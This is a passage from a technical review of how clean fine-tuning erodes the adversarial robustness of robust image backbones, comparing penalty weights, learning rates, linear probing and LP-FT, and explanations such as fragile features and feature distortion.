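where g₀ is the original robust backbone, g is the copy in training, and λ is the penalty weight. A very large λ holds the features almost still, as in linear probing, and a λ near zero gives ordinary full fine-tuning. The idea comes from Learning without Forgetting, a method for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one.

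Training ran for 20,000 steps. The first half updated only the head, and the second half updated all the weights except the batch normalization parameters. The attack was PGD-20 at 8/255. The last column compares each row with the one above it, giving the points of robust accuracy lost per point of clean accuracy gained.

| Penalty weight λ | Clean | Robust | Ratio | Robust points lost per clean point gained |
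|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% | 0.25 | |
| 0.01 | 77.73% | 17.55% | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% | 0.22 | 0.0 |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% | 0.01 | 1.4 |

Robust accuracy falls by 1 point as the first 6 points of clean accuracy are gained, and by 17 points over the next 10. The steepest drop comes between penalty weights of 0.0025 and 0.001. The share of correct answers that survive the attack already falls from 25% to 22% during that first gain, but robust accuracy stays nearly flat because the network gets more answers right before the attack.

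A linear probe on the same backbone had 17.70% robust accuracy, practically the same as the network with λ = 0.005, but its clean accuracy was 7 points lower. Freezing every weight was therefore stricter than necessary for this transfer. (The two runs are not perfectly matched. The linear probe trained on randomly altered copies of the images, while the penalized networks saw only the originals, because Shafahi and colleagues had computed g₀(x) once per image in advance.)

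The run with the weakest penalty is also a rough test of LP-FT on clean data, because the penalty is negligible and the head was trained first. Its robust accuracy was 0.61%, so starting from a good head did not preserve the backbone's robustness here.

The penalty is a weak defense compared with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself, which gives more than twice the robust accuracy of any row in the table and clean accuracy similar to that of the last two rows. The sweep is more useful for showing how robustness depends on how much the weights change.

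The penalty also controls robustness only indirectly. For any perturbation δ, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x+\delta)\|+\|g_0(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|+\|g_0(x)-g(x)\|.$$

The middle term on the right is the original backbone's feature shift, which fine-tuning cannot change. The penalty reduces the last term on the training images. The loss does not limit the first term, the difference between the two backbones on attacked images, because training includes no attacked images. A network could match the old features closely on clean images and still become fragile to small changes in those images. With λ at 0.005 or above, this evidently did not happen much.

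The same kind of penalty protects whatever the original features were good at. *LORE* (2025) considers a squared version for adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The original CLIP encoder was accurate but not robust, so the penalty was meant to preserve clean accuracy, and the trade-off with robustness was poor.

### The same penalty on other tasks

Shafahi and colleagues repeated the sweep on two random halves of CIFAR-100, taking a robust backbone trained on one half and training it on clean images from the other.

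| Penalty weight λ | Clean | Robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.14% | 17.26% | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 63.32% | 15.68% | 0.25 |
| 0.005 | 66.96% | 10.52% | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 73.30% | 1.92% | 0.03 |

The pattern is similar, but robust accuracy starts to fall steeply at a higher penalty weight. On CIFAR-10, a penalty weight of 0.005 kept 95% of the robust accuracy measured at a weight of 0.1. Here it kept only 61%. A penalty weight that preserves robustness on one task can therefore be too weak for another, even when the new images come from the same dataset as the old ones.

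When the task did not change, much weaker penalties were enough to preserve most of the robustness. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, each on clean images from its own dataset. With λ = 0.00001, the CIFAR-100 network's clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.53%, and its robust accuracy fell from 22.76% to 21.83%. The CIFAR-10 network gained 0.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.5 points of robust accuracy. In the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a penalty 100 times stronger left only 4.70% robust accuracy.

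These networks had already learned to classify the images, so the clean loss probably changed their weights little. Their small gains in clean accuracy fit this explanation. The penalty's absolute strength matters less than its strength relative to how strongly the new task's loss pushes the weights to change.

Robustness even seemed to increase in some of the same-dataset runs. With λ = 0.001, the CIFAR-100 network's PGD-20 accuracy rose from 22.76% to 24.31%. But its accuracy under the CW attack rose only from 23.16% to 23.17%, so the improvement is probably an artifact of PGD. Shafahi and colleagues did not report CW results for the sweeps on new tasks.

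### Small learning rates on the original task

A small learning rate can limit the change in the weights without a penalty term. Zhu and colleagues lost only about 1 point of robust accuracy when they trained every layer of a robust network on clean images from its original task. They started at a learning rate of 0.001 and divided it by ten halfway through. They warn that a large learning rate can push the weights far from their adversarially trained values, and that the best rate varies with the architecture and dataset.

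Mixing old and new weights also controls the distance, without further training. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a robust ImageNet transformer on clean ImageNet images for a third of an epoch, one epoch or three epochs. They then averaged the original and fine-tuned weights in different proportions and attacked the resulting networks with 40-step PGD at 4/255. As the share of fine-tuned weights rose, robust accuracy gradually fell and clean accuracy gradually rose.

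Small changes to a robust network's weights can raise clean accuracy without reducing robustness. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned only the least critical layer and moved its weights part of the way towards their new values, robust accuracy at first rose by about 0.3 points, and clean accuracy rose too.

Neither study changed the task. On a new task, the old network has no head for the new classes, so the new head can't be averaged with an old one. A linear probe could supply the missing head. Averaging the probed network's weights with those of a fully fine-tuned copy would then repeat Shafahi and colleagues' sweep on other backbones with little compute.

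### Learning rates and common corruptions

*Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) provides evidence on learning rates in transfer to a new task, but it tests robustness to 15 common image corruptions, such as blur, noise and snow. These corruptions do not depend on the network, and no attacker searches for the worst change, so good results do not imply adversarial robustness. The paper's main measure is the performance drop, the percentage of clean performance that a model loses on average when the images are corrupted.

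They started from ImageNet networks and trained them for object detection on COCO (locating and naming the objects in a photograph) and semantic segmentation on ADE20K (labeling every pixel). The learning-rate experiment used a ResNet-50 backbone that had no adversarial training but was pretrained with PRIME, a method that trains on randomly corrupted images. Each run could change every weight and had the same computing budget.

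| Task | Learning rate | Performance drop under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.01 | 29.7% |
| | 0.005 | 30.8% |
| | 0.0025 | 26.1% |
| Detection | 0.04 | 22.3% |
| | 0.02 | 22.0% |
| | 0.01 | 21.8% |

Smaller learning rates lowered clean performance on both tasks. Yamada and Otani say the smaller drops partially confirm their expectation that small steps preserve robustness, which seems fair given the mixed results. For detection, a fourfold cut in the learning rate changed the drop by half a point, which could easily be chance. For segmentation, the middle rate gave the worst result, and only the smallest gave a clear improvement. Because the budget was fixed, the runs with small learning rates may also have stopped before fully learning the task.

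In the same paper, the section "Adversarially-trained Networks do not Transfer Robustness to Downstream Tasks" is again about robustness to corruptions, not to adversarial attacks. Yamada and Otani took four of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s, adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, and fine-tuned all their weights for detection and segmentation. They never attacked the resulting models.

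On corrupted ImageNet images, the network with the smallest budget did best, but after fine-tuning it had the largest performance drop of the four on both tasks. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help transfer robustness, since the order on ImageNet did not carry over. Yet the networks with larger budgets lost a smaller share of their performance to corruption after fine-tuning, so some benefit of adversarial training may have survived. Their clean performance was also lower, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

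In the paper's other experiments, corruption robustness also depended on the new task. Two ResNet-50s trained on altered images to resist corruptions kept an advantage over an ordinary ResNet-50 on detection and segmentation, even after full fine-tuning. When Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the same networks on CIFAR-10, the ordinary one was the most robust. A small Swin transformer with no special training had the smallest drop on detection and segmentation. Yamada and Otani suggest that fine-tuning is less likely to erase robustness that comes from a network's architecture than robustness stored in its weights.

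### How robustness changes during training

Most studies attack a network only after training has finished. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li and colleagues attacked their networks throughout training, every 50 steps for the first 700 steps and less often after that. Across seven methods and five datasets, robust accuracy at first rose with clean accuracy, then declined. The trade-off appeared within the first three epochs.

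But their backbone had only standard pretraining, their attack budget was tiny, and they list adversarially trained models as future work. The study therefore describes how a standard network gains and loses a little robustness during fine-tuning. It doesn't measure how quickly an adversarially trained backbone loses its robustness.

Robust accuracy can rise at first just because the new head is learning, since the head starts with random weights and gets almost every image wrong. The later decline is better evidence of a real loss. On Caltech256, robust accuracy fell by more than half from its peak while clean accuracy held or improved, so a smaller share of the correctly classified images stayed correct under attack.

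The last gains in clean accuracy reduced robust accuracy more on some datasets than on others. Robust accuracy stayed fairly stable over the final 2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but fell sharply over roughly the final 10 points on Caltech256 and the bird-species and dog-breed datasets. That sharp fall resembles the steep part of Shafahi and colleagues' sweep, although the backbones and budgets are very different.

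The table below compares the methods by the area under their trade-off curves, where larger is better. Li and colleagues also tested Compacter, a compressed adapter that they placed in the attention layers, and IA3, which learns to rescale activations.

| Method | Weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
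| Biases only | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| IA3 | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapters | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues conclude that methods which alter the attention layers tend to balance accuracy and robustness better than linear probing or full fine-tuning. This holds for Compacter on the three harder datasets, but not for the whole group, because LoRA and adapters also change the attention layers and score below both linear probing and full fine-tuning on Caltech256. Training only the biases, which Li and colleagues treat as a peripheral change, ranks first or second on every dataset.

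Li and colleagues note that bias tuning reaches higher peaks but then loses robustness faster, which may not show in the area under the curve. With the robust Swin backbone of Hua and colleagues, bias tuning on clean Caltech256 images removed nearly all the robustness that linear probing kept. A ranking of methods on a standard backbone therefore can't be used to predict which method will preserve the robustness of a robust one.

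Robust accuracy can also peak and then decline when every training image is attacked. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) describes this as robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training lowers robust accuracy on test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) continued the adversarial training of a published robust ImageNet model without lowering the learning rate, and the model's performance gradually deteriorated. A decline over time therefore does not by itself show that clean data caused it. A useful control would continue adversarial training for the same number of steps.

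### What to expect from early stopping and small steps

A small learning rate limits how far the weights can move only if training is also short. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, if no gradient is longer than G, the distance between the weights θ after T steps and at the start satisfies

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|_2\le \eta\,T\,G.$$

For the same G, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and 100,000 steps at 0.0001 have the same limit on how far the weights can move. Someone who lowers the learning rate and then trains until clean accuracy stops improving may therefore end up with much the same network as at the higher rate. Distance is also an imperfect guide to how much robustness is lost, since retraining a tiny first convolution can remove most of it.

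Short training with small steps can preserve nearly all the robustness on the original task, as the same-dataset experiments show. Stopping early would probably save some robustness on a new task too, because Shafahi and colleagues found intermediate networks that were more accurate than a linear probe and about as robust. But they found those networks by varying a penalty, and ordinary fine-tuning may not pass through the same networks. None of the experiments here measured robustness under attack repeatedly while a robust backbone trained on clean images from a new task, or compared learning rates for such a transfer.

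Early stopping also depends on which accuracy is used to choose the checkpoint. The usual rule keeps the one with the highest clean validation accuracy, which in Li and colleagues' experiments would often come after robust accuracy had peaked. A better procedure is to save checkpoints frequently from the start, attack each one on a few hundred held-out images from the new task, and choose among them using both clean and robust accuracy. The comparison should include a linear probe, because if no checkpoint matches its robustness with higher clean accuracy, updating the backbone brought no benefit.

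## Why training on clean data removes robustness

An ordinary training loss measures only how well a network classifies unperturbed images. It does not rise when the network becomes easier to attack, and it often falls when the network starts to use patterns that predict the label well but are easy to alter. This is the best-supported explanation for why clean fine-tuning makes a robust backbone fragile. Large errors from a new head with random weights may also distort the backbone, but they cannot be the whole cause, because robustness can disappear even when fine-tuning starts from a well-trained head.

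### Fragile features and the clean loss

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined these patterns for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its usefulness on clean images and its usefulness under attack are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

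A fragile feature is useful on clean images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. Unlike adversarial training, clean training does not penalize such features.

To see what this means for transfer, suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, equals the label y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. The second, x₂, always equals 0.1y. An attacker can shift each number by up to 0.2. The usefulness of x₁ is 0.8 on clean images and 0.6 under attack. After scaling by 10, the usefulness of x₂ is 1 on clean images and −1 under attack.

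A robust backbone might compute g = x₁ and ignore x₂. With a positive head weight, the classifier predicts the sign of g and is right for 90% of images. The attacker can move g from 1 to 0.8 or from −1 to −0.8 but cannot change its sign, so robust accuracy is also 90%. Linear probing can change the size of the head weight, but every prediction stays the same as long as the weight stays positive.

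Full fine-tuning can change the backbone to g = a·x₁ + b·x₂. A prediction is right when y·g is positive. This product is a + 0.1b when x₁ matches the label and −a + 0.1b when it does not, so the classifier reaches 100% clean accuracy only if b is more than 10a. The best attack shifts x₁ and x₂ against the label, which lowers y·g by 0.2(a + b). If x₁ matches the label, that leaves 0.8a − 0.1b, which is negative once b is more than 8a.

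With a = 1 and b = 12, y·g is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 when x₁ matches the label and −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 when it does not, so every clean prediction is right. The attack subtracts 0.2 × 13 = 2.6, leaving −0.4 and −2.4, so every prediction under attack is wrong. The table shows how the results change as b rises to 12 with a fixed at 1.

| b | y·g if x₁ matches, clean → attacked | y·g if x₁ does not match, clean → attacked | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
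|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 → 0.8 | −1.0 → −1.2 | 90% | 90% |
| 7 | 1.7 → 0.1 | −0.3 → −1.9 | 90% | 90% |
| 9 | 1.9 → −0.1 | −0.1 → −2.1 | 90% | 0% |
| 12 | 2.2 → −0.4 | 0.2 → −2.4 | 100% | 0% |

Raising b always increases y·g on clean images, because x₂ always agrees with the label. The cross-entropy loss therefore keeps falling as b grows. By b = 9, the classifier has lost all its robustness, while its clean accuracy has stayed at 90%. The drop is sudden because the images in the example take only a few values. Real images vary more, but robustness also fell steeply in Shafahi and colleagues' penalty sweep once the backbone could move far enough.

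Any classifier that labels all four inputs correctly on clean data must mislabel all four under attack. The input (1, 0.1) belongs to class +1 and (1, −0.1) belongs to class −1, and the attacker can turn either into the other. The same is true of the two inputs with x₁ = −1.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

The example simplifies one in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Their data have one robust feature that matches the label y with probability p and many weak features, each normally distributed around ηy with a variance of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each one by 0.06 reduces that to 0.1%.

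They proved that any classifier with a clean error of at most e has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

against an attacker who can shift each feature by 2η. For p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have up to 76% robust accuracy, but one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%. The final few points of clean accuracy can therefore cost a lot of robustness.

The theorem describes a task where a classifier can't reach high clean accuracy without using fragile features. It is unclear whether real tasks are like this, since people recognize objects well and small pixel changes rarely mislead them. Tsipras and colleagues point out that clean training can still produce a fragile classifier when an accurate and robust one exists, because training can use fragile features that improve accuracy even if high accuracy doesn't require them.

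They also tested the idea with linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training produced a robust classifier when they kept only the features that correlated fairly strongly with the label. As they added features with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. The robust classifier needed no attacked images in training because few fragile features remained in the data.

### Evidence from real images

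Ilyas and colleagues did something similar for deep networks by building new versions of CIFAR-10. To remove fragile features, they started with a random image for each training image x, changed it until its features in an adversarially trained network nearly matched those of x, and labeled it with x's label. An ordinary network trained on these new images had good clean and robust accuracy on the original test set. When they built the images using a standard network's features instead, the newly trained network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

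For the opposite test, they altered each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. Almost every image in this dataset looks mislabelled to a person. A network trained on it still classified ordinary test images well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real images.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images, like everyday photographs, contain fragile features. Pretrained networks are often adapted to medical data.

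*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questioned how useful fragile features are. It compared networks trained on natural Tiny ImageNet images with networks trained on versions that contained only robust or only fragile features. With supervised training, the robust version preserved 88.0% of the natural-image accuracy and the fragile version 64.5%. With a diffusion model followed by a linear probe, the robust version preserved 86.1% and the fragile version only 14.1%. The paper concluded that fragile features are mostly shortcuts for supervised classification.

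This is a good objection to treating fragile features as generally meaningful, but it does little to weaken the explanation for fine-tuning, which is usually supervised classification. A bigger problem for that explanation is their finding that networks trained on the supposedly robust dataset had only limited robustness under AutoAttack. Removing fragile features from the data apparently does not guarantee a robust network, so some of the vulnerability must come from the network itself.

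*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes a similar distinction between attacks that add or remove features that are predictive across the dataset and attacks that exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues also allowed for the second kind. Clean fine-tuning could produce new blind spots without making the network more accurate, since the loss does not constrain the network's outputs on images very close to the training images.

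### Do fragile features return during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can bring fragile features back only if adversarial pretraining removed them, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that it removes many. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features overlap. The paper's theoretical explanation uses a network that has to reconstruct a set of features. If an attack flips feature i, the reconstruction error rises by (yᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where yᵢ is the correct value and x̂ᵢ is the network's output. The flipped features also interfere with others, so dropping them lowers the adversarial loss.

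Fine-tuning on clean data removes this reason to leave out fragile features. A linear probe is safer because it can only use what the frozen backbone still computes. But the backbone still computes some less stable features, and a head trained on clean data can rely on them, as seems to have happened with Jiang and colleagues' contrastive backbone.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues use fragile features to explain why robustness first rises and then falls during clean fine-tuning. They think the new parameters first learn to use the pretrained features, which improves both clean and robust accuracy, and that the model later learns predictive but fragile details in the new images. They suggest this is why the trade-off is steeper for bird species than for CIFAR-10. Their pretraining data covered all ten CIFAR-10 classes, but telling apart 200 kinds of bird requires finer details than recognizing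 a bird.

The pattern fits, but they inferred the role of fragile features from accuracy curves without measuring the features. They also used a standard backbone, which had little robustness to lose. A stronger test would fine-tune a robust backbone on two versions of the same new dataset, one natural and one with fragile features removed by the 2019 method. If the model kept much more robustness on the altered version, fragile features in the new data would be the likely cause of the loss.

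Full fine-tuning sometimes reduces robustness without improving accuracy. When Hua and colleagues adapted a robust ViT to Caltech256, full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing on both clean and attacked images. If the fine-tuned network had mainly learned fragile features that are useful for new images, its clean accuracy should have been higher.

Overfitting is a plausible cause of the lost robustness. With only 57 training images per class, a large network can find patterns that fit those images by chance. Tsipras and colleagues note that brittle features can come from noise when data are limited. Such features lower the training loss and give an attacker more to exploit, but do not help on test images.

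*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this process in robust overfitting, where long adversarial training reduces robustness on test images. It compares each network's most robust checkpoint with its final one. Without an attack, the final network still correctly classified many of the test images that had lost their robustness. The network had kept the features that identify the class, but had also memorized noise that an attacker could use to override them. If this happens even when every training image is attacked, it could easily happen in clean fine-tuning, where the loss doesn't penalize it.

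### The feature distortion theory

Hua and colleagues explain the success of linear probing differently. They say that it avoids distorting the robust features, an idea that comes from the 2022 paper by Kumar and colleagues. That paper analyzes a network with two linear layers,

$$f(x)=v^{\top}Bx,$$

where the matrix B is the backbone and the vector v is the head. For the squared error on training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the gradient for the backbone is

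$$\nabla_B L=-2\sum_i \big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,v\,x_i^{\top}.$$

Every term in the gradient contains a training input. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, the gradient updates never change Bu, the features in that direction. Fine-tuning therefore changes features only along directions that appear in the training data, and the head has to work with both the changed and the unchanged features.

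For example, suppose the input has two values, x₁ and x₂, the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained backbone already computes that sum. The only training input is (1, 0), with the correct output 1. Linear probing learns v = 1, which gives the correct output for every input.

Full fine-tuning trains both layers, starting from v = 0 in the head and b₁ = b₂ = 1 in the backbone, which computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Of the backbone weights, only b₁ receives a gradient, because x₂ is always 0 in training. With very small steps, v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts, so v² − b₁² stays at −1. Training ends when v·b₁ = 1, which gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The output for (1, 0) is now right, but the output for (0, 1) is 0.79 instead of 1, because b₂ is still 1 and v stopped growing before it reached 1.

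Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the head starts at zero or at random, and the new inputs include directions missing from the training data, the error on those inputs stays above a certain level throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not help. That level depends on how far the initial head is from the best one, and it is positive when the pretrained features are good enough. If the pretrained features are perfect, starting from the probed head avoids the error because there is nothing left to correct.

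Their measurements on deep networks support the theory for distribution shift. On Living-17, an animal dataset whose shifted test images show different species from the training images, full fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted images. LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009. Across ten distribution shifts, LP-FT averaged 68.9% accuracy on the shifted data, compared with 66.2% for linear probing and 59.3% for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% even when they used the shifted test data to choose its stopping point and learning rate.

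### Why distortion need not make a network fragile

The theory concerns errors on inputs that differ from the training data. An attacked image is arguably such an input, but an attacker looks for small changes that have a large effect. A network can be wrong about unfamiliar inputs without being very sensitive to small changes.

The two-input case shows this. If an attacker can shift each input by up to ε, the output changes by at most

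$$\varepsilon\big(|v\,b_1|+|v\,b_2|\big).$$

The output can change by 2ε after linear probing. After fine-tuning from v = 0 it can change by about 1.79ε, so the distorted network is slightly less sensitive. Fine-tuning from v = 2 ends at v ≈ 1.82 and b₁ ≈ 0.55, and the output can then change by 2.82ε, which makes this network more sensitive than the linearly probed one. Both fine-tuned networks give the wrong output for (0, 1), but whether fine-tuning makes the network easier to attack depends on the head's starting value.

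Experiments also suggest that adversarial robustness can fall during fine-tuning without a similar fall in robustness to distribution shift. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues fine-tuned networks on one style of image from the DomainNet dataset, such as clip art, and tested them on other styles. Accuracy on the other styles rose and then levelled off, while adversarial robustness on their other datasets usually peaked and then declined. Full fine-tuning had the highest peak accuracy on unseen styles, averaging 73%, and linear probing had the lowest, 61%. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite order on DomainNet in 2022, with 55.5% for full fine-tuning and 79.7% for linear probing, though they used a different backbone and different styles. Feature distortion evidently does not harm every transfer, even under the kind of shift the theory covers.

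### LP-FT on robust backbones

If the damage to the backbone comes from the random head, LP-FT should preserve much more robustness than ordinary full fine-tuning. Nern and colleagues tested this in 2022 on both of their robust backbones, training only on clean images. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-20, both in percent.

| Backbone and budget | New task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
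|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| | Intel Image | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| | Intel Image | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

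With the CIFAR-100 backbone, LP-FT destroyed nearly all the robustness on CIFAR-10, leaving even less than full fine-tuning from a random head. Shafahi and colleagues got a similar result when they started from a pretrained head and used a negligible penalty. Fine-tuning can therefore remove robustness even when it doesn't start from a random head.

It may still contribute to the loss in some transfers. On Intel Image, LP-FT kept 27.1% robust accuracy, almost 20 points more than full fine-tuning but less than half of what linear probing kept. With the ImageNet backbone, LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on Fashion-MNIST.

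Part of LP-FT's advantage could come from shorter training. Its full fine-tuning stage lasted half as long as ordinary full fine-tuning, 10 epochs instead of 20 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and 5 instead of 10 for the ImageNet one. Fine-tuning from a random head for the shorter time would show how much the linear-probed head contributed. The shorter training also makes the CIFAR-10 result with the CIFAR-100 backbone more convincing, because LP-FT kept less robustness there than ordinary full fine-tuning did, despite half as many epochs of fine-tuning.

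Feature distortion could still explain the loss of robustness under LP-FT if the probed heads were not good enough, but the results only partly fit this explanation. The theory's guarantee for LP-FT assumes perfect pretrained features, but the CIFAR-10 probe on the CIFAR-100 backbone misclassified 29% of images. Fine-tuning therefore still had many errors to correct, and each correction changes the backbone. If this were the main reason, LP-FT should help most where the probe's clean loss is lowest. That loss was 0.82 on CIFAR-10, 0.61 on Intel Image and 0.45 on Fashion-MNIST. LP-FT did help on Intel Image and not on CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST it was 4 points less robust than full fine-tuning.

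Preserving the pretrained features does not by itself explain the ImageNet results on Fashion-MNIST either. Linear probing, which leaves the backbone fixed, gave no robust accuracy there, so the backbone must have changed during LP-FT for robust accuracy to reach 73.9%.

A good initial head helps more reliably when fine-tuning is adversarial. Hua and colleagues found that starting from an adversarially trained head instead of a random one raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 points on average over five datasets. Adversarial fine-tuning keeps the penalty on sensitivity, so the head's effect on the backbone is easier to see. Fine-tuning on clean data lacks that penalty, and a better initial head doesn't restore it.

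### Locating the damage in the features

Clean fine-tuning could make a classifier fragile by making the features less stable or by making the head amplify their instability. The adversarial sensitivity score S and the head norm H help to separate these. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, Nern and colleagues measured the following:

| New task | Method | Head norm H | Score S | H × S | Loss gap under attack |
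|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | 4.40 | 0.98 | 4.3 | 0.73 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 1.31 | 8.93 | 11.7 | 8.70 |
| | LP-FT | 4.42 | 6.44 | 28.5 | 14.10 |
| Intel Image | Linear probing | 3.05 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 0.47 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 1.10 | 6.86 | 7.5 | 5.62 |
| | LP-FT | 3.07 | 3.02 | 9.3 | 3.06 |

On CIFAR-10, the head is much smaller after full fine-tuning than after linear probing, so a larger head cannot explain the rise in S. But part of that rise could be only a change of scale.

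The comparison is cleaner for LP-FT because its head started as a linear probe and ended with almost the same norm (4.42 against 4.40), yet S rose from 0.98 to 6.44. The head did not shrink to compensate for larger features, so an attack could shift the class scores much further than before. Most of the damage is therefore in the features. The head may also have turned towards less stable features without changing its norm, which these numbers don't measure.

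*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* helps explain why the norms differ so much. It found that the head's norm grows more during linear probing than during full fine-tuning. Linear probing can reduce the loss only by changing the head. Full fine-tuning can also improve the features, and once the network fits the training data, little gradient remains to increase the head's norm.

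The same paper shows how the head's size affects later changes to the backbone. To a first approximation, one round of fine-tuning changes the features of an image x by

$$\eta\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,V_0^{\top}d_i,$$

where η is the learning rate, V₀ is the initial head and dᵢ is the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities for training image i. The matrix Θ describes how much training on one image affects the features of another. The change in the features is proportional to the size of V₀. Multiplying by the head again gives the resulting change in the scores, which is proportional to the square of that size. A larger head can therefore change the scores by a given amount with less movement in the features.

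That helps keep the features close to their original values, but it is less helpful against attacks because a large head also magnifies every feature shift that an attacker causes. On CIFAR-10, S was 28% lower after LP-FT than after full fine-tuning, but the head norm H was more than three times as high, and attacks raised the loss by 62% more. But the product H × S is only an upper limit on the damage. On Intel Image, it was higher after LP-FT than after full fine-tuning, yet LP-FT was more robust.

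With the ImageNet backbone, LP-FT made the features more stable on the small-image datasets, as full fine-tuning had. S fell from 15.7 to 9.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 53.2 to 5.1 on Fashion-MNIST. The clean loss has no term for attacks, but making very unstable features more stable can still lower it, because small differences between training images would otherwise affect the predictions. Once the features are stable enough for clean images, further stability no longer lowers the loss. This may be why clean fine-tuning can improve a very unstable backbone but make a stable one much less stable.

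A more direct test would freeze the backbone after clean fine-tuning and train a new head on attacked images. If robustness returned, the fine-tuned backbone would still contain stable features that its own head did not use. If it did not, those features would be gone or too weak to use. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* uses a ratio to compare how much the backbone and the head contribute to vulnerability. A ratio above 1.5 means the backbone dominates, and a ratio below 0.67 means the head does. Comparing this ratio before and after fine-tuning a robust backbone would show whether the balance had shifted.

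### Whether forgetting is a separate explanation

Training on clean data could remove robustness through catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when a network trains on a new task. Forgetting does happen in this kind of transfer. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet backbone on CIFAR-10 and found that its ImageNet accuracy fell about as much with clean training images as with images altered to prevent a network from learning from them.

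Clean fine-tuning on ImageNet itself made Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues' robust ImageNet transformer less robust, even though the task stayed the same. If robustness disappears because a new task overwrites an old one, clean training on the original images and classes should do little harm. This prediction may distinguish forgetting from the other explanations, and without such a difference, calling the loss forgetting does not explain much.

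One could reasonably count classifying attacked images as the old task, and say that the network forgot it when those images disappeared from training. Forgetting would then be almost the same as the first explanation, since in both, robustness declines because the new loss no longer includes attacks.

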